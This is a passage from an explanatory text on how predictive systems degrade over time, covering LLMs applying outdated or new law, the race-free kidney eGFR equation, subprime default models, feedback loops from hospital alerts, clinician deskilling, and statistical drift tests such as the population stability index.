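Prior and colleagues describe a driver whom German police stopped in March 2017 on suspicion of drunk driving. An officer unlawfully ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was available. In August 2017 a new rule allowed police to order such samples themselves in certain traffic cases, so a system that looks up today's code will wrongly approve what the officer did.

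The study used 312 questions of this kind, which a language model wrote and legal experts checked. Some depended on an amendment made after the tested models' training ended, and others on an older version of the law. The models answered from memory, with a web search, or with a dated archive of German statutes. When a model used the archive, a program extracted the date from the question and removed every version not in force on that date. The model then received the relevant sections of the remaining versions.

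The archive helped with both kinds of question. On recent amendments, GPT-5.1 got the outcome fully correct 40% of the time from memory, 47% with web search and 83% with the archive. The 40% overstates its ability, since many questions had a yes-or-no answer and none of its reasoning from memory earned full marks. On questions about a single older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 35% from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with the archive. DeepSeek V3.2 improved much less, from 37% to between 44% and 50%.

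Web search worked better for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones, by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because search engines favour recent pages. Prior and colleagues found no significant difference without web search. They say their evidence that the models themselves favour new law is mixed.

Stronger evidence of such a preference comes from China, where a Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the new code in half of them and an older statute in the other half. Nine language models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the governing provisions in the right version. The score was the number of correct provisions divided by the number of provisions cited by the model or the court. Every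 model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the errors consisted of applying the new code where an older statute governed.

The models seemed to have the necessary knowledge but rarely used it on a case. Shown the text of a provision, they could tell whether it came from the code or its predecessor at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of abstract questions about when each applies. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them retroactively raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to about 0.1. Since the comparison covered only old-law cases, it doesn't show whether the reminder also led models to apply old law where they shouldn't.

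Huang and colleagues' cases are harder than the German questions because a real dispute involves several dates. Someone might guarantee a loan in 2016, the borrower might default in 2021, and the court might rule in 2023. A filter can remove the wrong versions of the law only after somebody has decided which event determines the version that applies. Some exceptions also let a newer provision apply to older events, for instance where the old law had a gap. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trains search agents to find the law for the right time, but 1,098 of its 1,664 test questions mention a specific year, which makes it easier to decide which date matters.

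### Linking each rule to its authority

A system's owners can handle most of these problems with careful records. They need an archive of every version of the relevant law or guideline, with the dates on which each applied. They also need a register that links every encoded rule, label and grading criterion to the authority behind it. For the German tenancy rule, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
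|---|---|
| Encoded rule | A tenant may object to a notice by email |
| Authority | German Civil Code, section 574b(1), first sentence |
| In force | From 1 January 2025 |
| Previous rule | Objection in writing, with a signature |
| Date that decides | When the tenant objects |
| Depends on this rule | One instruction to the language model, 900 labelled cases |
| Test cases | Identical emails of 20 December 2024 (invalid) and 20 February 2025 (valid) |

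With such a register, the owners can respond to an amendment in a few steps:

1. Look up everything that depends on the amended provision.
2. Ask a lawyer or clinician whether the rule has changed or only its wording.
3. If the rule has changed, add the new version and keep the old one for older disputes.
4. Relabel the affected cases, or stop training on them.
5. Rerun the test cases, including pairs that differ only in their dates.

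The second step needs a person because an edit as small as the one to the Bankruptcy Act can change an outcome. For the same reason, a statistical monitor, which looks for unusual inputs or results, is a poor substitute for reading the amendment. The last step could follow the example of *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how programs that predict court judgments handle 31 types of statutory change.

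Dated archives are the best-supported part of this approach. In the Thai study, models scored 0.47 points higher on repealed law and 0.11 points higher on amended law when their search tool was limited to the law in force at the time rather than to current law. The gain was smaller than when the models received the right provisions directly, partly because the dated search found only 48% of the provisions they needed. Weaker models that seldom searched gained nothing.

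Building an archive can also be difficult. The UK, Australia and Canada publish past versions of their statutes, but Germany has no official public archive that a computer can read, so Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website. None of these studies tested a full register, but without one, the owners have to search the whole system for anything an amendment might affect, and they may not remember why somebody wrote a particular rule.

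### Training methods that follow time

Researchers have also tried to account for time when training models. In *ChronosLex*, T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) used six legal document classification tasks, such as assigning topics to British and EU legislation or identifying which human rights a court case concerns. They first trained one model on the older half of the documents and another on the newer half, then tested both on later documents. The model trained on newer documents did better on all six tasks. A model trained on both halves did better still, so the older documents were still useful.

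Developers usually train a model on documents from all periods shuffled together. ChronosLex instead trains on one period at a time, from earliest to latest, so that the most recent documents influence the model last. In tests that moved forward through the years, this ordering alone improved results on the two British tasks and worsened them on the other four, probably because the model lost too much of what it had learned earlier.

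T.Y.S.S and colleagues then added techniques that limit forgetting. One mixes stored examples from earlier periods into each new round of training. Another, called LoRA, freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights. LoRA scored between 0.3 and 3.3 points higher than ordinary shuffled training on micro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong labels. On one human-rights task, however, it scored slightly lower on macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that such techniques improved every measure on every task.

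T.Y.S.S and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, go further and let the model decide when to expand. A small language model (GPT-2 medium) reads European court judgments in date order. The program tracks perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. If perplexity rises well above its recent level, the program adds a new "expert", a small set of trainable weights, and stops changing the earlier ones. To process a new document, it measures the distance $d_i$ from that document to the closest cluster of texts on which each expert trained, and blends the experts with weights

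$$w_i=\frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Experts trained on similar texts get more weight. T.Y.S.S and Vuong report better perplexity and better generated text than with the comparison methods, but these measures don't show whether the text is legally correct.

Both methods follow changes in legal language rather than changes in legal rules. An amendment that alters one cross-reference would hardly affect perplexity, so LexTempus would probably not add an expert for it. If two tenants sent nearly identical emails, one in December 2024 and the other in February 2025, the emails would get nearly the same blend of experts, although only the second is a valid objection. As Prior and colleagues point out, both methods also adapt only after new legal texts have reached the training data, while a new statute can bind people from its first day. The methods may help a system adapt to gradual changes in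 how courts write, but they can't replace a dated archive.

### Race and the kidney-function equation

Medicine has a well-documented case of a standard that changed on a known date. Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Doctors calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In September 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation that does not use race.

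For a man with a creatinine level $c$ above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two equations are

$$\text{eGFR}_{2009}=141\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209}\times 0.993^{\text{age}}\times 1.159\ \text{(if Black)}$$

$$\text{eGFR}_{2021}=142\left(\frac{c}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

For example, two men aged 50, one Black and one white, both have a creatinine level of 3.6. Under the old equation, the Black man's eGFR is 21.5 and the white man's is 18.6. Under the new one, both have an eGFR of 19.7. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR falls to 20. The white man qualifies under either equation, but the Black man qualifies only under the new one.

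The new equation reversed the direction of the typical error for Black patients and increased its size for others. When its developers compared it with direct measurements of filtration, it was typically 3.6 units too low for Black patients and 3.9 too high for others. The old equation had been 3.7 too high for Black patients and 0.5 too high for others. The task force also objected to using race, a social category, as if it were a biological measurement. A hospital that monitored only the old equation's accuracy would therefore have had no warning that the standard was about to change.

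The change also affected tools that use eGFR as an input. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for example, estimates a patient's chance of kidney failure within two or five years. Its developers fitted it to eGFR values from older equations. In its commonly used four-variable version, a fall of 5 units in eGFR multiplies the predicted hazard by $e^{0.5567}$, or about 1.74. Switching to the new equation therefore raises the Black man's predicted hazard by about 22% and lowers the white man's by about 12%, though neither man's kidneys have changed. Anyone who runs such a tool has to recheck its predictions with the new values and may have to refit it.

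From January 2023, the US transplant network also required hospitals to correct past decisions by finding Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment and crediting them with the lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing.

Laboratories adopted the new equation at different times, so a hospital's eGFR column can mix old and new values, much as Clalit's LDH column mixed results from two test kits. The eGFR column is easier to repair, because anyone with the creatinine result, age and sex can recalculate the old values exactly. A hospital that stored only the final eGFR also has to find out which equation each laboratory used on the day of the test.

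## When using the system changes the conditions

An organisation can change the conditions by using a system, whereas the virus, the test kit and the amended statute all came from outside the systems they affected. Lenders may stop collecting facts that a credit model does not use, doctors may save the patients whose deaths a model predicted, and professionals who rely on a tool may lose some of the skill it was built to copy.

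*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, uses the term performative prediction for cases where a prediction changes what it was meant to predict. It writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the cases an organisation meets after deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining on new data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the retrained model changes the data again.

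### Lenders who stopped asking

Soft information is anything relevant to repayment that a lender can't easily document or prove to someone else. A loan officer might learn that an applicant's job is insecure, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to pass on.

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to pay for soft information. But after 2000, US lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors couldn't check a loan officer's impressions, so they priced the loans on hard information. A lender gained little by turning away an applicant with an insecure job, and it lost the sale.

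Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Twenty have insecure jobs and default 40% of the time, while the other 80 default 5% of the time. A loan officer who asks about jobs refuses 15 of the 20. Of the 85 people who get loans, about 6 default, or 7%. If the officer stops asking and lends to everyone, 12 of the 100 default. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 7%, because it was fitted only to people the officer had approved after asking about their jobs. This is called the selective labels problem.

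Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in subprime mortgages that lenders sold between 1997 and 2006. Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans at the start of that period and almost 85% by the end. The researchers fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, using credit scores, interest rates, loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's value) and other recorded terms. They then used the model to predict which later loans would default within two years.

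| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Between 2001 and 2004 the predicted default rate halved, while the actual rate fell only slightly. Average credit scores were rising, so the borrowers looked safer on that measure.

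Several other results fit the explanation that lenders had stopped collecting soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% in 2006, which suggests that loan officers' other impressions had less influence on the rate. Prediction errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information should matter most. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used only earlier loans to predict defaults on low-paperwork loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that interest rates predicted default less accurately as lenders sold more loans.

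The results are less clear when loans are compared by paperwork. Soft information should matter less when a lender has documents proving the borrower's income and assets. With a model refitted each year, the average error for 2006 loans was 20.1 points where paperwork was limited and 9.8 where it was complete. The difference is in the expected direction, but 9.8 points is still a large error. For 2001 and 2002 loans, the two groups had nearly the same error, although securitisation was already growing.

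### Other explanations for the mortgage errors

Falling house prices explain part of the error. Refitting the model each year reduced the average error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points, and adding later changes in each state's house prices reduced it to 6.1. For 2005 loans, the same steps reduced it from 14.7 to 8.3 and then to 4.9. This is a demanding test because no lender could have known those future prices, but state averages may hide steep local falls. House prices can't easily explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because national prices were still higher two years later.

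Interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score became more alike. They should have spread out if cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, since lenders would have charged those borrowers more. Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had artificially raised their scores, which should then have dropped soon after the loan. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's errors were concentrated among those with low scores.

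Fraud is harder to rule out. Herndon (2015) describes it as particularly severe in loans with little or no documentation, where the model also did worst. Unexpected defaults result both from an invented house value, which puts a false number in $X$, and from an unasked question, which leaves a fact in $U$. A careful loan officer might have prevented either problem.

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) presents the strongest challenge, using millions of mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016. Default models also did badly on loans made after 2008, when the kind of securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock argue that the relationship between the recorded facts and later events that trigger default is unstable. For example, the same deposit gives much less protection if house prices are about to fall.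 This shows that default models can fail even if lenders don't stop collecting soft information, though lenders may still have stopped before 2008.

So the model clearly underpredicted defaults, but it is uncertain how much of the error came from lost soft information. The two studies also differ on whether a longer loan history helps. Rajan and colleagues warn that it mixes loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests, a machine-learning method.

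Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated from past behaviour may no longer hold when people's incentives change. Like lenders, applicants respond to incentives. Those who know how a credit model scores them can change their finances to score better without becoming more likely to repay.

### Alerts that prevent the outcome they predict

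Doctors use a warning system to prevent the harm it predicts. If they succeed, the records will contain a warning with no harm after it, which looks like a false alarm, so the system will seem less accurate than it is.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 hospital patients will die without extra treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 70 of those who would die, and prompt treatment saves 50 of the 70.

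| | If staff ignore the alerts | If staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged patients | 70 | 20 |
| Deaths among the 900 others | 30 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged patients who die | 70% | 20% |
| Deaths that the model flagged | 70% | 40% |

The alerts have halved the number of deaths, yet both measures of the model's accuracy have fallen sharply. A better treatment would make the model look even worse, and if it saved all 70, every alert would look like a false alarm.

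Suppose the hospital then retrains the model on the new records. In those records, 20% of patients like the flagged ones died, so the new model puts their risk at 20%. If staff act only when the risk is above 50%, they no longer give these patients early treatment, and deaths return to 70. Retraining on those deaths would bring the alerts back. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem. The old score now affects the outcome, so an update that ignores this effect gives miscalibrated risks.

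The same problem affects the first test of a new model if the hospital already has a warning system. The new model may correctly pick out patients whom the old system has already helped to save, and be counted as wrong each time. *The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that standard evaluations can give paradoxical results for this reason.

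The size of the effect depends on how often an alert changes the outcome, which is difficult to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews a study of a sepsis warning system in which patients had 18.7% lower mortality, after adjustment, if staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study was not randomised, and staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when an infection is obvious, both of which could affect survival anyway. A before-and-after study of another sepsis model, also not randomised, estimated a similar reduction of 17%.

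Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure the problem in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025). They studied CHARTwatch, a model that since 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. For the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, the researchers assumed that an alert saved a patient about 10% of the time. Each simulated round of retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated.

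They also tried removing every patient who triggered an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have changed the outcome. This may help, but it discards the genuine false alarms too. In the example above, it would remove 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave only the 20 who died. The risk calculated from the remaining records would be 100%, when the true risk without treatment was 70%. Statisticians have developed more careful corrections, which depend on assumptions about which patients staff chose to treat.

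### False alarms that come true

Retraining can also push a model in the opposite direction. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient is about to die, so doctors stop trying to cure the patient and provide only comfort care. If the patient dies, the record shows a correct prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example from lending, in which a model scores an applicant as risky and the lender therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the default.

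*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) studies the effects of retraining on such records. It defines error amplification as the decline in a model's performance when its mistakes corrupt the labels used for its next update. This definition excludes correct alerts that prevent an outcome, which need a different remedy.

The size of the corruption is easy to calculate. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who would die anyway, $\gamma$ the share of the others whom the model wrongly flags, and $p$ the probability that a false alarm leads to death. The death rate in the new records is

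$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,\gamma\,p$$

With $\pi=0.10$, $\gamma=0.10$ and $p=1$, the rate is 19%, and nearly half of those who die would otherwise have lived. The next model learns that patients like them usually die, so it flags more of them. Its measured accuracy can look stable or even improve, because its predictions match the deaths it helped cause.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with intensive-care records. They used a model that predicted death within 48 hours and updated it once a year. In most experiments they set $p$ to 1, which they call a worst case. Real doctors reject some alarms, and a patient may survive a wrong decision. If $p$ were 0.05 in the calculation above, the death rate would rise only from 10% to about 10.5%. The simulations therefore show how the process works, but not how fast it happens in hospitals.

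Some choices slowed the decline. The alarm threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, flagged 19% of survivors. A stricter threshold that flagged 9% scored slightly worse at first but kept the model more accurate in later years. When more than a few false alarms got through, simpler models also declined less than complex ones, which fit the corrupted labels more closely.

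Human checking helped more than a stricter threshold. In one comparison, a model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors but only half of those errors affected the outcome, while another wrongly flagged 10% and all of those errors did. Both started with about the same number of corrupted labels, but the first deteriorated less. The stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while random correction also removes some confident ones. The benefit of human checking depends on doctors being able to recognise false alarms and willing to reject them.

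A silent trial, in which the model runs but staff don't see its predictions, can't reveal either effect, because nobody acts on them. One model can also spoil the data used to retrain another. If a kidney-injury alert leads to treatment that prevents deaths, for example, it changes the records used to retrain a mortality model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes a researcher who calls this a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals track which patients were affected by predictions. Anyone retraining a model needs that record to tell which outcomes an alert might have changed.

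### Colonoscopies without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can raise this rate by marking suspicious spots on the live video. In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined what happens to doctors' detection rates when the AI is off.

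*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres and included only colonoscopies performed without AI. The researchers compared the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool with the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69).

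The doctors may have come to rely on the tool's markings and searched less carefully without them. But nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI. The patients in the second period might have had fewer adenomas, detection might already have been falling, or the season might have made a difference, since each period lasted only three months. The confidence interval also matches one calculated by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent. Because only 19 doctors performed them, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

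The review's search found no other direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance falls after they use AI. A prospective trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, addresses this question with a related measure from the national registry, the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 mm.

Beginners may respond differently. It's plausible that the AI's markings teach a beginner where to look, while an experienced doctor mainly learns to wait for them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors in Krakow who had trained with AI to others who had trained conventionally. Those who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors,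 so differences in talent could explain the result.

### How weaker experts make errors harder to see

Professionals can also become more deferential without losing any skill. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes automation bias, in which clinicians go along with an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. Organisations often check a system against their experts' answers, so both deference and lost skill affect how well the check works.

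Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question about X-rays, and a hospital measures how often its radiologists agree with the tool. Working alone, the radiologists are right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the tool's. The table compares them with equally skilled radiologists who half the time accept the tool's answer without thinking.

| | Agreement when the tool is right 80% of the time | Agreement when the tool is right 70% of the time |
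|---|---|---|
| Radiologists always judge for themselves | 74% | 66% |
| Radiologists accept half of the tool's answers without thinking | 87% | 83% |

If the tool gets worse while the radiologists become more deferential, their agreement with it rises from 74% to 83%. A manager watching that figure would conclude that the tool had improved.

More generally, let $e$ be the experts' accuracy when they judge for themselves and $d$ the share of cases in which they simply accept the tool's answer. If the tool's accuracy falls by $\Delta$, agreement falls by

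$$(1-d)(2e-1)\,\Delta$$

When independent experts are right 90% of the time, a 10-point fall in the tool's accuracy lowers their agreement with it by 8 points. If they defer to the tool half the time and their own accuracy has dropped to 80%, agreement falls by only 3 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) uses simulations to examine how too much trust in a model can delay noticing that it has deteriorated.

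Experts who defer to the system may also stop gathering the facts that would expose an error. For example, an emergency physician who has already decided to follow the bleeding score has less reason to ask about blood thinners.

Retraining the system can weaken even good experts' ability to judge it. Hatherley explains that people learn through repeated use when to trust a system and when to doubt it. An update can make that experience misleading. Research he cites found that the combined accuracy of people and system dropped sharply after updates and recovered only once users had learned how the new version behaved. Frequent retraining may therefore keep a model current but leave its users little time to learn where it goes wrong.

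An organisation can look for lost skill only if its experts sometimes work without the system. The Polish researchers could compare detection rates because the centres still performed some colonoscopies without AI. A centre that used AI for every patient could not make that comparison, and might discover a loss of skill only when AI was unavailable.

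## Detecting change before outcomes are known

A bank that grants a loan today may need a year to find out whether the borrower will default. Lenders don't want to wait that long to learn that a credit model has stopped working, so they regularly check whether today's applicants still resemble the people in the data used to build it, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Hospitals and courts also have to wait for outcomes. Until then, an organisation can examine only the recorded inputs, the system's outputs and the way staff respond to them.

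### The population stability index

Lenders' most common check is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands, usually by credit score, and compares the share in each band now, $a$, with the share when developers built the model, $e$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum (a-e)\ln\frac{a}{e}$$

| Score band | Share when built ($e$) | Share now ($a$) | $(a-e)\ln(a/e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
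| High | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Lenders customarily do nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model if it is above 0.25. This lender would therefore do nothing, even though the share of applicants with low scores has risen by half.

That could be the right response. Suppose 2% of borrowers in the high band default, 5% in the middle band and 15% in the low band. The new mix raises the overall default rate from 5.5% to 6.8%, but the model would predict this increase because the rate within each band has not changed. The lender needs to set aside more money but doesn't need a new model. The index measures only how far the mix has moved, so it would also be 0.063 if the mix had moved the other way, towards safer applicants.

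*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Edward Lewis and calls them arbitrary. Lewis didn't derive them from sample size or from how much change would do damage.

An index that is near-certain evidence of change at a large lender could be noise at a small one, because shares in a small sample vary more by chance. If the population hasn't changed, $n$ times the index approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where $n$ is the number of current applicants. With three bands, the probability of an index of 0.063 or more is then about $e^{-0.063n/2}$, which is 21% for 50 applicants and practically zero for 1,000.

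In simulations with 50 borrowers and ten bands, Potgieter and colleagues found that the index exceeded 0.25 in 24% of trials even though nothing had changed. Some banks do have portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers. With 500 borrowers and a real change equivalent to 0.1 on the index, the index almost never exceeded 0.25. They count this as a failure too, but a value of 0.1 warrants only an investigation on Lewis's scale, so the false alarms are the stronger criticism of the index.

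In one proposed test, a lender first decides how much change it can tolerate in any band's share, $\delta$, and then tests whether the real change is larger, using a threshold that depends on the sample size and number of bands. If no band's share moves by more than $\delta$, the overall default rate can move by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the bands' default rates. For three bands with default rates of 2%, 5% and 15%, a tolerance of 10 percentage points allows a change of at most $0.10\times(2\%+5\%+15\%)=2.2$ points. This translates the tolerance into a change in the default rate, which a lender cares about, but the bound holds only while each band's default rate stays the same.

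### Comparing old cases with new ones

More general statistical tests check whether two samples come from the same population. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several of them on small images altered in known ways.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one numerical input at a time. For every possible value, the analyst calculates the share of old cases and the share of new cases at or below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. In the table above, the largest gap is 10 percentage points. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. It assumes that the cases are independent. Its standard version also assumes a continuous measurement, so it needs adjusting when values are grouped into bands.

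Testing inputs one at a time misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are young and half have large debts. If the older applicants used to have the large debts and the younger ones now have them, the proportion of young applicants and the proportion with large debts are both unchanged.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. The analyst chooses a similarity score $k$ that is 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, then averages it over pairs of cases:

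$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})}+\overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})}-2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}$$

If old and new cases come from the same population, the average similarity among old cases, among new cases and between the two groups is about equal, and the result is near zero. If those averages are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. The analyst then shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times to see how often chance alone produces a result that large. The result depends on whether the similarity score captures differences that matter. The method becomes slow with many cases because it compares every pair, and it becomes less sensitive with many inputs.

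Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new. The analyst trains it on half the data and tests it on the rest, with equal numbers of old and new cases. If the two groups are alike, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. Someone guessing on 1,000 test cases would get 540 or more right less than 1% of the time, so that score would be good evidence of a change. A score near 500 is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since the classifier may be too crude to find a difference.

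The classifier also ranks the cases that look most typical of the new period. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label those cases and checking whether the original system gets them right. If it gets many of them wrong, the change is probably harmful. This takes much less expert time than labelling every case.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

To estimate how a change in the inputs has affected a system's accuracy before outcomes are known, an analyst can reweight old results to match the new mix of cases. Suppose the lender's model was right about 95% of past borrowers in the high band, 90% in the middle band and 80% in the low band. When 50% of borrowers were in the high band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the low, its accuracy was 90.5%. With a new mix of 40%, 30% and 30%, it should be 89%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026)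 notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each outcome given the inputs, hasn't changed. Here, that means the model's accuracy within each band is the same as before.

A model that gives probabilities allows a more direct estimate. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, start from the fact that if a model is well calibrated, 60% of the cases it scores at 0.6 will turn out positive. Suppose it scores 1,000 borrowers, flagging 200 with an average default risk of 0.60 and passing 800 with an average risk of 0.05. The expected results are:

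| | Will default | Will repay |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 |
| Passed | 40 | 760 |

The estimated accuracy is therefore $(120+760)/1000=88\%$, and the model should catch 120 of 160 defaults, or 75%. The lender gets these figures on the day it scores the applicants.

Accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence are only as good as the calibration of that confidence. Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public data sets, each with a familiar portion and a portion from different conditions. On the familiar portions, the estimated accuracy was on average within half a percentage point of the truth. On the unfamiliar portions, it was within about 6 points for seven data sets. In the eighth, from an online tutoring platform, true accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but the model's confidence stayed high, so the estimate remained at about 90%, an error of 31.6 points.

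Newer methods adjust for changes in the inputs. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) tested one such method on more than 900 combinations of model and US census data, and it outperformed the alternatives. Some of the researchers on both papers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

A few known outcomes would help a great deal. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that the calibration assumption is hard to check without known outcomes. They correct the estimate using a small sample of cases with known outcomes from each period.

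### Why these methods can miss a relationship shift

In the earlier example, the lender's defaults roughly doubled when a failing employer's share of its applicants rose from 5% to 25%, although no recorded input changed. Suppose the lender had run every check described so far:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Population stability index | 0 | 0 |
| Largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0 | 0 |
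| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the old-versus-new classifier | 50% | 50% |
| Model's accuracy, estimated from its confidence | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Model's true accuracy | 94.7% | 89.5% |

A better test of the same kind wouldn't help. Each of these alarms depends only on the recorded inputs and on outputs calculated from them. If the distribution of the inputs is the same as before, so is the probability of an alarm:

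$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{relationship has changed})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{nothing has changed})$$

If only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, a test with no outcome data and a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the change 5% of the time, however many cases it examines.

Real changes often affect something the system records, as Clalit's new test kit did. The lender might also notice more applications. If the other 950 applicants kept applying at the same rate, total applications would have to rise from 1,000 to about 1,270 for the failing employer's share to reach 25%. The methods in the table would miss this 27% rise because they compare shares and averages, but a branch manager might well ask what was causing it.

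### A simulated decline in a mental-health classifier

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) tested several monitors against a relationship shift. Its classifier uses 22 survey answers to predict whether someone in the technology industry has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. The classifier relies most on whether the condition interferes with work.

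The researchers fitted a simulator to the survey and generated new respondents under a scenario in which more and more people whose work suffers try to help themselves instead of seeking treatment. Over 20 steps, they weakened the link between work interference and treatment by up to half, without changing the distribution of the 22 inputs. The classifier's precision, the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

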